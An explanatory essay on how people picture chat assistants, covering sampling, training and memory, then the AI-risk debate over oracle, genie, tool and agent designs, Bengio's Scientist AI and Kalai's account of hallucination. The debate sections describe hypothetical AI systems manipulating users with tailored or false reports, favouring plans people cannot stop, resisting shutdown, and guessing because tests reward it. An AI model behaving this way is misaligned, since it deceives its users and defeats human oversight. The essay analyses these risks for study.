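# Tool, Oracle, Genie or Agent: Mental Models of AI Systems and the Errors They Produce

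## What a chat assistant is and what a mental model of it does

A chat assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are examples. Each is built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers have trained to give probabilities for the next piece of a text. Other software around the model stores conversations, searches the web, runs calculations and blocks some kinds of content. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center poll in which 49% of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Searching for information was the most common use.

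Few of these people know how the program works, but most manage to use it by relying on some idea of what it is, such as an oracle that knows the answers, a genie that grants requests, a tool, a library, a colleague or a character. Psychologists and designers call such an idea a mental model. It guides what people ask for, how far they trust the reply and whether they check it, so a wrong model tends to produce its own kind of mistake. To see where a model is wrong, readers need at least a rough understanding of how the program works.

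### One question, step by step

When a user types "What is the longest river in France?", the software first splits the text into tokens, the units the model works on. A token can be one character, a whole word or something in between. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Another OpenAI help page explains that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens.

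The software puts the user's question after a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the product, and ends the text with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. For example, the sample system prompt in OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a helpful assistant that turns corporate jargon into plain English. The model's input therefore resembles a script that stops where the assistant's line should begin.

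The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far. Suppose the reply so far is "The longest river in France is the". The numbers below are invented, and the example allows only four tokens to keep the table small.

| Next token | Probability | Range for the draw | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Loire" | 0.80 | 0.00–0.80 | 0.972 |
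| " Seine" | 0.12 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.022 |
| " Rh" (the start of "Rhône") | 0.06 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.005 |
| " Gar" (the start of "Garonne") | 0.02 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.001 |

To pick one, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose range contains it. A draw of 0.41 gives "Loire", which is correct. If another user asks the same question and the draw is 0.87, the same model produces "Seine", which is wrong. The software adds the chosen token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Later probabilities depend on earlier picks, so once "Seine" is in the text, the sentence may well go on to give the Seine's correct length in support of the wrong answer.

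The decoding policy is the rule for picking a token. A greedy policy always takes the most probable one. A temperature setting T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. The last column shows the resulting probabilities at T = 0.5, where the draw of 0.87 now gives "Loire" as well. At T = 2, the probability of "Loire" falls to 0.55.

### Training, and the software around the model

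The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. With the probabilities in the table, the error is 0.22 if the text continues with "Loire" and 2.12 if it continues with "Seine". The measure compares the model's probabilities with the text and has no separate term for truth.

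This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given only the question about France, a base model might answer it or write a second quiz question, because lists of quiz questions are also a common kind of text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the main methods. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward outputs that people prefer, and, for mathematics and code, reward outputs that a program can verify. Many recent models also learn to write out their working before the answer. This working is called a chain of thought, and the product may hide it. In the river question, a few lines comparing lengths may move nearly all of the probability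 to "Loire" before the answer starts.

Users interact with a deployed system, which includes the model and everything around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The model can draw on two things, its weights and its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can process at one time. When a product searches the web, its software fetches pages and puts extracts into that window. Other tools work in much the same way. The model produces text in an agreed format, and the software treats it as a command and adds the result to the context. Many rounds of this make an agent loop.

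A model may use a fact poorly even when the fact is in its context. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to be highest when the relevant passage is near the beginning or end of the context. It also cites a finding that passages a search ranked highly but that lacked the answer made a model less accurate, while random passages improved its accuracy by up to 35% in some configurations. A human reader would be unlikely to behave this way, yet most people rely on intuitions about human readers when they use a chat assistant.

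### Four distinctions

Arguments about these systems often go wrong because the two sides are talking about different parts of them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) proposes four distinctions to keep the parts separate. The article is a Perspective with no data of its own, so the distinctions should be judged by whether they help. The first three follow fairly directly from how the systems work, but the fourth is more contentious.

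**Training objective and deployed system.** Pretraining optimises a language model to predict the next token, and each run of the model still computes such a prediction. People who call the finished product "autocomplete" miss that this does not determine what the product can do. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to public genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

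A model's learned distribution is different from a particular sample. The second column of the table is a distribution, and "Seine" was a sample from it. Someone who asks once and sees "Seine" has learned very little about the model, since someone who asks ten times can expect about eight "Loires". Lin applies the same distinction to bland prose, which is weak evidence that a model is "the average of the internet" because decoding settings and post-training contribute a lot to the blandness.

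A chat assistant can draw on three kinds of memory. Parametric memory is what training has left in the weights, a lossy compression of the training text. It includes facts such as that the Loire is a French river. Contextual memory is whatever is in the context window now, including the conversation so far, such as the user's remark five minutes ago that she is writing for children. External memory consists of logs, user profiles and documents that the product stores elsewhere and inserts into the context when its software selects them as relevant. If the assistant brings up her children's ages a month later, the product has probably stored them in external memory.

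People confuse these kinds of memory, and this affects how they use chatbots. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of the interviewed users believed that a chatbot's memory lasts only as long as one conversation, and some opened a new chat to "reset" it when it got stuck on a flawed instruction. Opening a new chat clears the contextual memory but may leave the external memory intact, so it works for getting a chatbot unstuck but doesn't reliably protect private information.

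**Task competence and agency.** A system can do a task well without having beliefs, desires or intentions about it. Lin makes the stronger claim that LLMs do not have human-like understanding, unified beliefs or consciousness, but concludes that the article's framework does not settle whether they understand or have agency. These two statements are hard to reconcile, but the distinction between competence and agency does not depend on the stronger claim. Showing that a system can solve equations does not show that it has aims, which would require separate evidence.

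### What a mental model is

In research on human-computer interaction, a mental model is a person's internal representation of a system, built up through use and shaped by their prior knowledge and expectations. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give roughly this definition. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, describe a novice who believes that a computer displays whatever she types and remembers it after she presses "save". Her model contains no disks or files, but it lets her predict correctly that she will lose her work if she switches the computer off without saving.

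A mental model has to work, but it does not have to be technically accurate and usually isn't, as the psychologist Donald Norman wrote in a 1983 chapter (partly available on Perlego). He also found that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to "run" in the head. Norman distinguished them from conceptual models, which people devise for teaching or understanding, as the Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* explains. For example, a diagram of tokens and sampling is a conceptual model, while what a student remembers of it a month later is a mental model, which may leave out the sampling.

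Researchers do not use the term "mental model" consistently. Sanchez and colleagues complain that it is conflated with related ideas such as "folk theory", and that methods differ widely, with some researchers interviewing people, others asking for drawings and others setting prediction tests. A drawing and a prediction test may not measure the same thing, so the findings are hard to combine.

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) divide mental models into functional models, which cover how to use a thing, and structural models, which cover how and why it works. In their experiment, they gave 62 people an internet radio station that they could steer, and told everyone that it would play music by similar artists. Half also learned how the program worked out which artists were similar. The participants whose understanding improved most over the five days of the study were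 significantly more likely to get the station to play what they liked.

For a chat assistant, a functional model might be "type a question, read the answer, rephrase if it is no good". This is enough for many uses, but it doesn't explain why the same question got two different answers, or why the assistant has forgotten the start of a long conversation. A structural model can help there if it is right, but it can also be wrong, as with "it looks things up". Even a sound structural model does not make people vigilant. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) found that people who had learned how a writing assistant worked left more grammatical errors in their letters than people who had learned only how to use it. This may differ from the radio result because steering a radio and catching someone else's errors are different tasks.

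### From expectation to error

A mental model leads to errors through ordinary decisions. Users' expectations of a system affect what they ask it, how much they trust the reply and how much they check it. When something goes wrong, they use the same model to explain it, and that explanation affects their next request. The literature supports the general link between mental models and errors better than it supports each step. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) holds that a user's mental model determines later performance and shapes trust and reliance. The work that Rismani and colleagues survey links inaccurate expectations both to over-reliance, where people accept output they should have rejected, and to unwarranted scepticism.

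A student who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine wants a line by Balzac about the Loire for an essay. She expects the chatbot to find a page containing such a line, or to return nothing if there is none. So she types three or four keywords and leaves out what the essay is about. She is also asking for exact wording, which a model working only from its weights may be unable to reproduce. The chatbot replies with a sentence, a novel and a year. She trusts the reply as she would trust a page she had found, and she doesn't check it because she thinks the chatbot has already looked it up. When her teacher cannot find the sentence in the novel, she concludes that the chatbot must have used a bad website, and next time she adds "reliable source" to the same sort of request.

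The lasting harm comes from her last step, where she notices the failure but learns the wrong thing from it, because a search engine that picks bad pages would explain the event well enough. Kulesza and colleagues cite a similar finding from a field study of software that predicted whether office workers were free for an interruption. Its users often tried to fit contradictory evidence into the mental model they already had. Prior knowledge also affects how people interpret a failure. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rapp and two co-authors in which people with a computing background, or long experience of LLMs, read a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and found it uncanny.

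The student's model is common. Some ChatGPT users interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) pictured a "super searcher" that runs a live keyword search and then combines the results. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, in which 45% thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database and only 28% thought that it guesses which words should come next. Among regular users the figures were 44% and 27%, so practice alone does not seem to correct the mistake. The analysis suggests that believing in a database lookup leads people to trust answers too much. That is plausible, but the figures it reports measure beliefs about the mechanism, not how much anyone trusted or checked a particular reply.

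*Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people about chatbots and the services that connect to them. Participants had simpler and more consistent mental models of third-party arrangements such as ChatGPT's than of first-party ones such as Google's Gemini, and they trusted the third-party ones more. Wang and colleagues attribute the greater trust to the simpler mental models. With only 21 interviews, it is hard to rule out that people thought less about a product's parts because they already trusted it.

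The search-engine model is also partly right. With web search switched on, the software fetches pages, and the student may get links that she can open. The wording of the answer still comes from sampling and can depart from those pages, but her expectation that a source exists is now reasonable. The chat window looks much the same with search on or off, so a mental model that works in one configuration can fail in another without the user noticing any change. Some of these failures are more serious than a spoiled essay. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's "ignore" list, and who may therefore send sensitive data to an outside company without knowing it.

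Every mental model leaves things out, so incompleteness is a poor reason to reject one. A fairer evaluation starts with the features of real systems that make the model reasonable to believe. The next step is to state its predictions in enough detail to distinguish it from rival models. For example, the search-engine model predicts that a request for a nonexistent quotation will return nothing, while the sampling model predicts that it may well return a made-up one. The last step is to identify where the predictions fail and in which configuration, because a failure that occurs only with search switched off calls for a narrower correction than one that occurs in every configuration.

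## Where the words oracle, genie, tool and agent come from

In the 2000s and early 2010s, long before anyone could chat with a large language model, a small group of writers on AI risk used "oracle", "genie", "tool" and "agent" to name the kinds of highly capable machine that people might be able to build and still control. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Each word named a design and carried a claim about what goes on inside the machine. Someone who calls a chatbot an oracle or a tool adopts part of that claim, usually without having heard the argument for it.

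### Bostrom's four categories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the categories in chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading guide to the book, lists his definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives, which may be long-range. A tool is a system not built to pursue goals.

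Suppose a town council has one system of each kind and gives all four the same request: "Reduce traffic deaths in the town."

| Category | What it does with the request | What it does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers that lower speed limits near the two schools would prevent the most deaths | Nothing, until someone asks another question |
| Genie | Changes the speed limits and the signal timings itself | Stops and waits for another command |
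| Sovereign | Treats road safety as a standing mandate and starts with the speed limits | Chooses its own next project, for years if need be |
| Tool | Scores the options that an engineer has entered and displays the ranking | Nothing, until the engineer changes the inputs and runs it again |

An oracle and a tool look much the same to the council, since both give it information to act on, but they may arrive at the answer differently. Bostrom allowed that an oracle could be a mere tool, but it could also be a rational agent that can act only by answering. Such an agent might favour an answer because of its effects, such as leading the council to ask easier questions next time, while a tool would have no such preference. The council could not tell which it had from a single answer about speed limits.

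The other categories are also hard to separate. If the council told a genie to "keep deaths below five a year", the genie would never finish and would work much like a sovereign. Grace tries to sort the categories by how far a system pursues goals and how much say people keep in what it does, but concedes that they don't quite fit. Tools end up in two places, and an oracle can count as a kind of tool or a kind of genie. One reader of her guide classed GPS driving assistants as genies, although a route planner was already the standard example of a tool.

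Bostrom also held that each kind of system could more or less emulate the others. The council could ask its oracle for instructions, carry them out, report back and ask for more, ending up with roughly what a genie would have done. He concluded that the categories differ in how people might keep control of them, not in what they can ultimately achieve, and that even their order of safety is less obvious than it seems. A genie's safety, for instance, depends a lot on whether it follows the user's intention or her exact words. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* renames Bostrom's genie. It describes a system that takes orders of limited scope, which it can complete with bounded effort, and that can check with the user before and during the work.

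### Karnofsky's tool

In May 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype, described Bostrom's scheme in an email to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The scheme then had only three categories: oracles, genies and sovereigns. Karnofsky was deciding whether the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on AI risk, deserved donations. In the published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argue about a system that Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked. He returned to it in a 2012 essay, and the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part.

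Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, and his argument rests on splitting a program into two steps. In step 1, the program calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D:

A* = the action A for which P(A, D) is highest.

A tool and an agent share this step, but in step 2 an agent executes A*, while a tool reports A* in a form the user can follow, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives.

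Suppose Alice wants to get to the airport. P is the negative of the travel time, so shorter trips score higher, and D is the road map with current traffic. The program scores the motorway at −34, the ring road at −38 and the town centre at −51 (the numbers are invented), so A* is the motorway. The tool shows the motorway and its toll, with the ring road as another option. Alice doesn't want to pay, so she takes the ring road. The agent makes the same calculation but starts the car and drives her onto the motorway.

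The tool only has to find the fastest route and display it, whether or not Alice takes it. Neither step instructs the tool to bring about a high value of P in the world. Karnofsky concluded that such a program has no reason to trick its user, and that describing it as "wanting" something is a category error. He added that almost all existing software could run this way. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with their scores and leave the choice to a person. Karnofsky therefore thought that a tool should be the default picture of a future AGI.

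He meant his tool to differ from the oracle that the institute's researchers imagined, which was an agent with its own aims, held captive and made to answer questions. He still agreed with Tallinn that a very capable tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that developers can separate calculating from executing, which Karnofsky found intuitive but said he was not highly confident of. The second is that the reporting step is as simple as drawing a line on a map. His critics concentrated on this second assumption.

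In his main objection, Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to turn the planner into a genie or a sovereign by adding a "main loop", a short program that repeatedly gets the best next action from the planner and carries it out. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." If it would be trivial, the tool is safe only as long as nobody writes the loop, which is much easier to write than the planner.

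### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) by dividing the route planner into four components that nobody knew how to build for general problems. The planner has to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without trying every possible one, and explain the result. An agent would need nearly all of this too, so in his view leaving out the execution step avoids little of the difficult work.

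He illustrates the search for plans with Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check whether a given sequence of moves solves the cube, but mathematicians and programmers needed about 30 years to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. To improve on human solutions to hard problems, a planner would have to do this kind of research inside step 1, including inventing and running new programs. The phrase "calculate which action is best" leaves out this work.

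Explaining the plan is also hard because developers need a way to measure how good a report is. Suppose the planner reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures a cancer. The user cannot check this by reading the report, so the developers decide to favour reports that people understand. If they reward reports that give the user accurate beliefs, the planner can still do harm, as in an example Yudkowsky took from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of his disease. The planner tells him that he will soon die of it, and he kills himself in despair. The report has given him an accurate belief and ended the disease at no cost. If the developers reward good outcomes instead, the planner may tell the user something false because believing it would lead him to do the right thing.

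In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) argues that nearly the entire problem lies in how the program summarises its plans. A program that scores its summaries by whether people will later agree with them could list a plan to kill everyone as a plan to cure everyone. He also points out that a plan is unlikely to succeed if people would abandon it halfway, so a planner that takes this into account will favour plans that nobody will want to stop or be able to stop. He judges a tool to be only slightly safer than an unconfined agent.

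Both replies assume a planner that chooses its reports for their predicted effect on the reader. Google Maps instead draws every route the same way, whatever Alice is likely to make of it. Karnofsky could have insisted on a fixed display like this, but it would fail on harder problems. As Yudkowsky points out, the honest explanation of a move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions, which no one can read. Developers can choose a plain report that people may not understand or a persuasive one that the program has tailored to them, and the choice becomes harder as the plans get more complicated. One of Armstrong's readers objected that Karnofsky had pictured a more transparent and less powerful system. The tool argument holds up well for such a system, because Alice knows the roads and can see when a route is silly.

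Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software usually waits for approval. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval. People notice the programs that prompt them and overlook the rest. The correction is fair, and it weakens Karnofsky's case for treating the tool as the default. It doesn't show that a general planner should act without approval, though, because a fuel controller works within limits that its engineers understand.

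### Why tools might become agents

People may not stick with tools, even if tools are safer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) gives two arguments for expecting people to switch to agents. The word "want" in the title is a joke about incentives and doesn't mean that the programs have wishes.

Gwern's economic argument is that agents are worth more to the people who use them. People who ask for directions want to be at their destination, and advice about the route is only a substitute. Waiting for a person also slows the process down. Here Gwern cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If human checking takes a fraction h of the time needed for each decision, improving the machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can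 at most double its speed this way.

The pressure to remove the human grows as the machine improves. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to draft a decision and a clerk takes one minute to approve it. The clerk accounts for 10% of the total time. If a newer program needs only six seconds, the clerk accounts for about 91%, and removing her makes the process eleven times faster. She may also become little use as a check. Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. The human partner improved the results at first, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

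This argument assumes that speed is worth a lot and that the check catches little. Both assumptions hold in high-frequency trading and in chess. They hold less well where the harm from one bad decision can outweigh the benefit of making a thousand good ones faster, or where the law requires someone to answer for the decision. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to remain. The engineer Eric Drexler took the opposite view of where AI was heading. In a Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler (2019) argues that AI research could accelerate rapidly even without AGI agents, because developers could automate the research task by task.

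Gwern's other argument concerns intelligence. He claims that a system that can choose its own data and its own computations will learn and infer better than one that can't, so an agent will beat a tool even at a tool's own work. He offers a short proof. An agent can always decline to act and simply report, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. If T is the set of strategies open to the tool, S the larger set open to the agent, and V the value of a strategy, then

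max V over S ≥ max V over T.

The inequality is correct, but we can infer little from it about real systems. It compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may find neither. Gwern states that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. The sign is also "greater than or equal to", so the agent may have no advantage. V measures only performance at the task. If it also counted the damage a badly trained agent might do, the larger set of strategies would include many that are worse than anything in T.

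Gwern's empirical examples are stronger. Some come from active learning, in which a system picks the data it learns from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material cracks, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If it receives test results at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can choose each test, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish after ten. He also cites AlphaGo, which learned Go by predicting the moves of human players and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

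What these examples support depends on what counts as acting. Gwern includes choices that a network makes inside a single computation, such as which part of the input to concentrate on. By that standard, Google Maps is something of an agent because it chooses which routes to examine. Karnofsky used the word to mean carrying out the plan in the world. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself on a simulated board and needed no access to anything else. The materials program could tell a technician which temperature to try next instead of controlling the furnace itself, and the technician could run the same ten tests, only more slowly. Karnofsky answered a similar objection this way in 2012, saying that if more data would help, the tool can report what to collect and why. For problems of this kind, much of the intelligence argument is the economic argument that having a person carry out the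 program's choices takes time.

The two arguments differ when a system needs millions of attempts in an environment that nobody can simulate. A robot hand learning to grip, for example, cannot consult a technician before every movement. In such cases a tool would learn less than an agent, as Gwern claims.

### What developers built instead

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, took part in the phone call that began the exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn. He said then that notions such as "friendly AI" might not apply at all to what actually happened. The four categories did apply to some extent, but the first LLMs weren't designed as any of the four. A base model has no list of possible actions, no parameter P that the user can set and no execution step, and it can continue a dialogue between a genie and a fisherman as readily as a railway timetable. Gwern had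 thought the idea that a tool might come to contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 LLM trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

Post-training then produced assistants that answer like an oracle and take orders like a genie. For most users they still worked as tools in Karnofsky's sense, since a person read the output and decided what to do with it. But developers had also shaped the reporting step by rewarding outputs that people preferred, so the wording of an answer depends partly on how earlier readers reacted to similar ones. This is a mild version of what Yudkowsky and Armstrong had described, because the shaping happens mainly in training and the model need not predict the reaction of the particular person asking.

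The step from assistant to agent took roughly the form that Tallinn had suggested. If Alice asks a chat assistant how to get to the airport, it writes that a taxi at nine would be best. If a company runs the same model in an agent loop with access to a booking service, the product books the taxi itself. Tallinn's loop had an explicit quantity to maximise, whereas here the goal is usually a sentence in the context window and the model itself proposes each action. In both cases, "tool" and "agent" describe the deployed system, so a user cannot tell from the model's name which one she is using.

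*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents by early 2025. This fits Gwern's prediction, but is weaker evidence for his reason, that agents are worth more to their users. The paper describes fierce competition between these companies, so some may be building agents because their rivals are, whether or not customers find them more useful.

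The meaning of "tool" has since changed. For Karnofsky, a system was a tool because it only reported. The essay *Keep the Future Human* defines "Tool AI" as a combination of general-purpose AI at a human-competitive level, narrow AI and guaranteed control, and gives advanced coding assistants as an example. Under this newer definition, a system can do much more than report as long as people reliably control it, so two people who agree that AI should remain a tool may want quite different products.

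### The case for building a non-agent

Some researchers still think the older distinction is worth designing systems around. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would track their own uncertainty.

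The argument for a Scientist AI starts from how developers train current systems. Rewarding a system for results can teach it to seek results its developers did not intend, and training it to imitate human text may give it human drives. An agent with almost any goal also has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. In this account, agency is a matter of degree and depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances, meaning what it is able to do. A person with locked-in syndrome, in the paper's example, may be highly intelligent and yet have no affordances. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but minimize goal pursuit and affordances.

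A follow-up paper turns this into a more exact design. The central component, in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, is a Predictor that takes a statement y and a context x and returns an estimate of

P(y | x, D),

the probability that y is true given the context and the training data. An ordinary LLM gives the probability that a piece of text comes next, which depends on what people tend to write. To keep the two apart, developers would record most sources as events. *AI Safety* (2026) uses the example of a company that states on a certain date that its product is safe. The Predictor's data would contain the fact that the company made the statement. Whether the product is safe would remain a separate question, to which the statement is only one piece of evidence.

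The other main requirement is that training must not depend on what happens after anyone uses a prediction. Suppose that publishing a forecast of victory for a candidate would encourage her supporters enough for her to win, while publishing a forecast of defeat would discourage them enough for her to lose. Either forecast would turn out to be accurate. If developers rewarded the system for accuracy after publication, it could give either forecast and so help decide the election. The 2025 proposal avoids this by having the system predict what would happen if its forecast had no influence on the world, so that only one forecast is correct.

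Scientist AI therefore goes further than Karnofsky's tool. Karnofsky argued that a program without an execution step would have no motive to mislead. Bengio's group accepts that a trained network might acquire such a motive anyway, and tries to show that the right kind of training would make this unlikely. Their 2026 paper proves a bound on the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, few possible Predictors do this, and nothing in the training would favour them. The proof depends on assumptions about training and about how rare the dangerous Predictors are. The paper also states requirements for turning raw sources into recorded events but does not supply a finished algorithm for it, so it is not yet known whether anyone can meet the conditions at scale. The guarantee does not cover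 honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

Gwern's economic argument applies fully to this proposal, because a company that sells predictions has to compete with companies that sell finished work. Bengio and colleagues write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems, and that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope coordination will be easier if people can get many of the benefits of AI without agents. The case for Scientist AI therefore depends on politics as well as better engineering.

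The Scientist AI proposal also includes using the system to check an agent's proposed actions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would still use the untrusted agent if the trusted system were about as capable. People might still use the agent to carry out work, since a system that only predicts will not do it.

A more basic objection is that a system that only answers may not exist. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) holds that a question-answering LLM in a world that persists between questions is already an agent, whose actions are text. Its answers change what people do, and those changes affect what they ask next. The same is true of any source people listen to, including a weather forecast, so this definition is too broad to settle the dispute. Bengio's group uses a narrower test, whether a system selects its outputs to bring about an outcome.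 A forecast of rain affects how many people carry umbrellas, but the forecaster did not choose it for that purpose.

Both papers by Bengio's group acknowledge that the narrower test still leaves the problem Tallinn raised in 2011. Someone can ask the Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, feed in the result and ask again. A single question about which chemical is most likely to kill a crop pest gets only a probability, but a program that asks such questions every few seconds and sends the answers to an automated laboratory is an agent, even if the Predictor inside it meets every condition in the proof.

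## Treating the system as an oracle

Bostrom's oracle is a machine that only answers questions. In everyday speech, an oracle is also a source whose answers people take as true. Someone who treats a chat assistant this way acts on its replies as she might act on her doctor's advice.

### Why a chatbot looks like an oracle

A search engine returns a page of links that may contradict each other, so the user has to compare them, whereas a chat assistant returns one answer without showing the others that sampling could have produced. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that language models imitate the way experts write, with citations, clear structure and assertive phrasing. Hallucinations appear in the same fluent prose as facts, so readers may mistake polish for reliability. The same assistant also answers questions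 about tax, rivers and rashes, which can make it seem competent at everything.

Chatbots are also often right, which is a better reason to trust them. But people mostly learn this by asking questions whose answers they already know or can easily look up, and those answers tend to appear in many texts. A lawyer who has tested a chatbot on capital cities and famous judgments has learned little about how well it will handle an obscure judgment.

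Someone who relies on an oracle assumes that its answers are accurate, that they do not depend on who asks or how, that a confident tone means the answer is well founded, and that the question has an answer at all. Any of these assumptions can be false with a chat assistant.

### Truth and the reward for guessing

In May 2025, a researcher asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a theory of why such errors arise and survive post-training. Kalai and two of his three co-authors work at OpenAI.

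The theory starts with base models and assumes, generously, that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues consider a test in which someone uses the model's probabilities to sort true statements from false ones, with equal numbers of each. They prove that the share of false statements a base model generates is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus correction terms that are usually small. A model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns that let it sort correct spellings from misspellings. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones and sorts them no better than chance. That error rate of one half implies that nearly every birthday it generates for such people is wrong.

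How often a base model gets facts wrong depends on how many of them are rare. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how often the next fact will be missing from the text.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that always responded "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, and post-training could in principle teach a model to say this whenever its chance of being right is low. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only gain points, as on a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for mistakes.

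They propose adding a penalty and stating it in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p exceeds t. With t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% it should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. When t is 0 there is no penalty, so the model should answer even if its chance of being right is one in a hundred.

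The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. In a hypothetical example, both get 70 of 100 questions right and are unsure about the other 30. One abstains on those, while the other guesses and gets 6 right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Always guesses | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

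Someone looking for an oracle would want a model that abstains when it is unsure, but the usual scoring gives a higher score to one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

The paper shows mathematically what a scoring rule rewards, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from that rule. It reports no experiment in which developers changed the scoring and the errors fell. The argument is still convincing as an account of the incentives, since companies compete on these tests. Web search reduces hallucinations, but the usual scoring still favours a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

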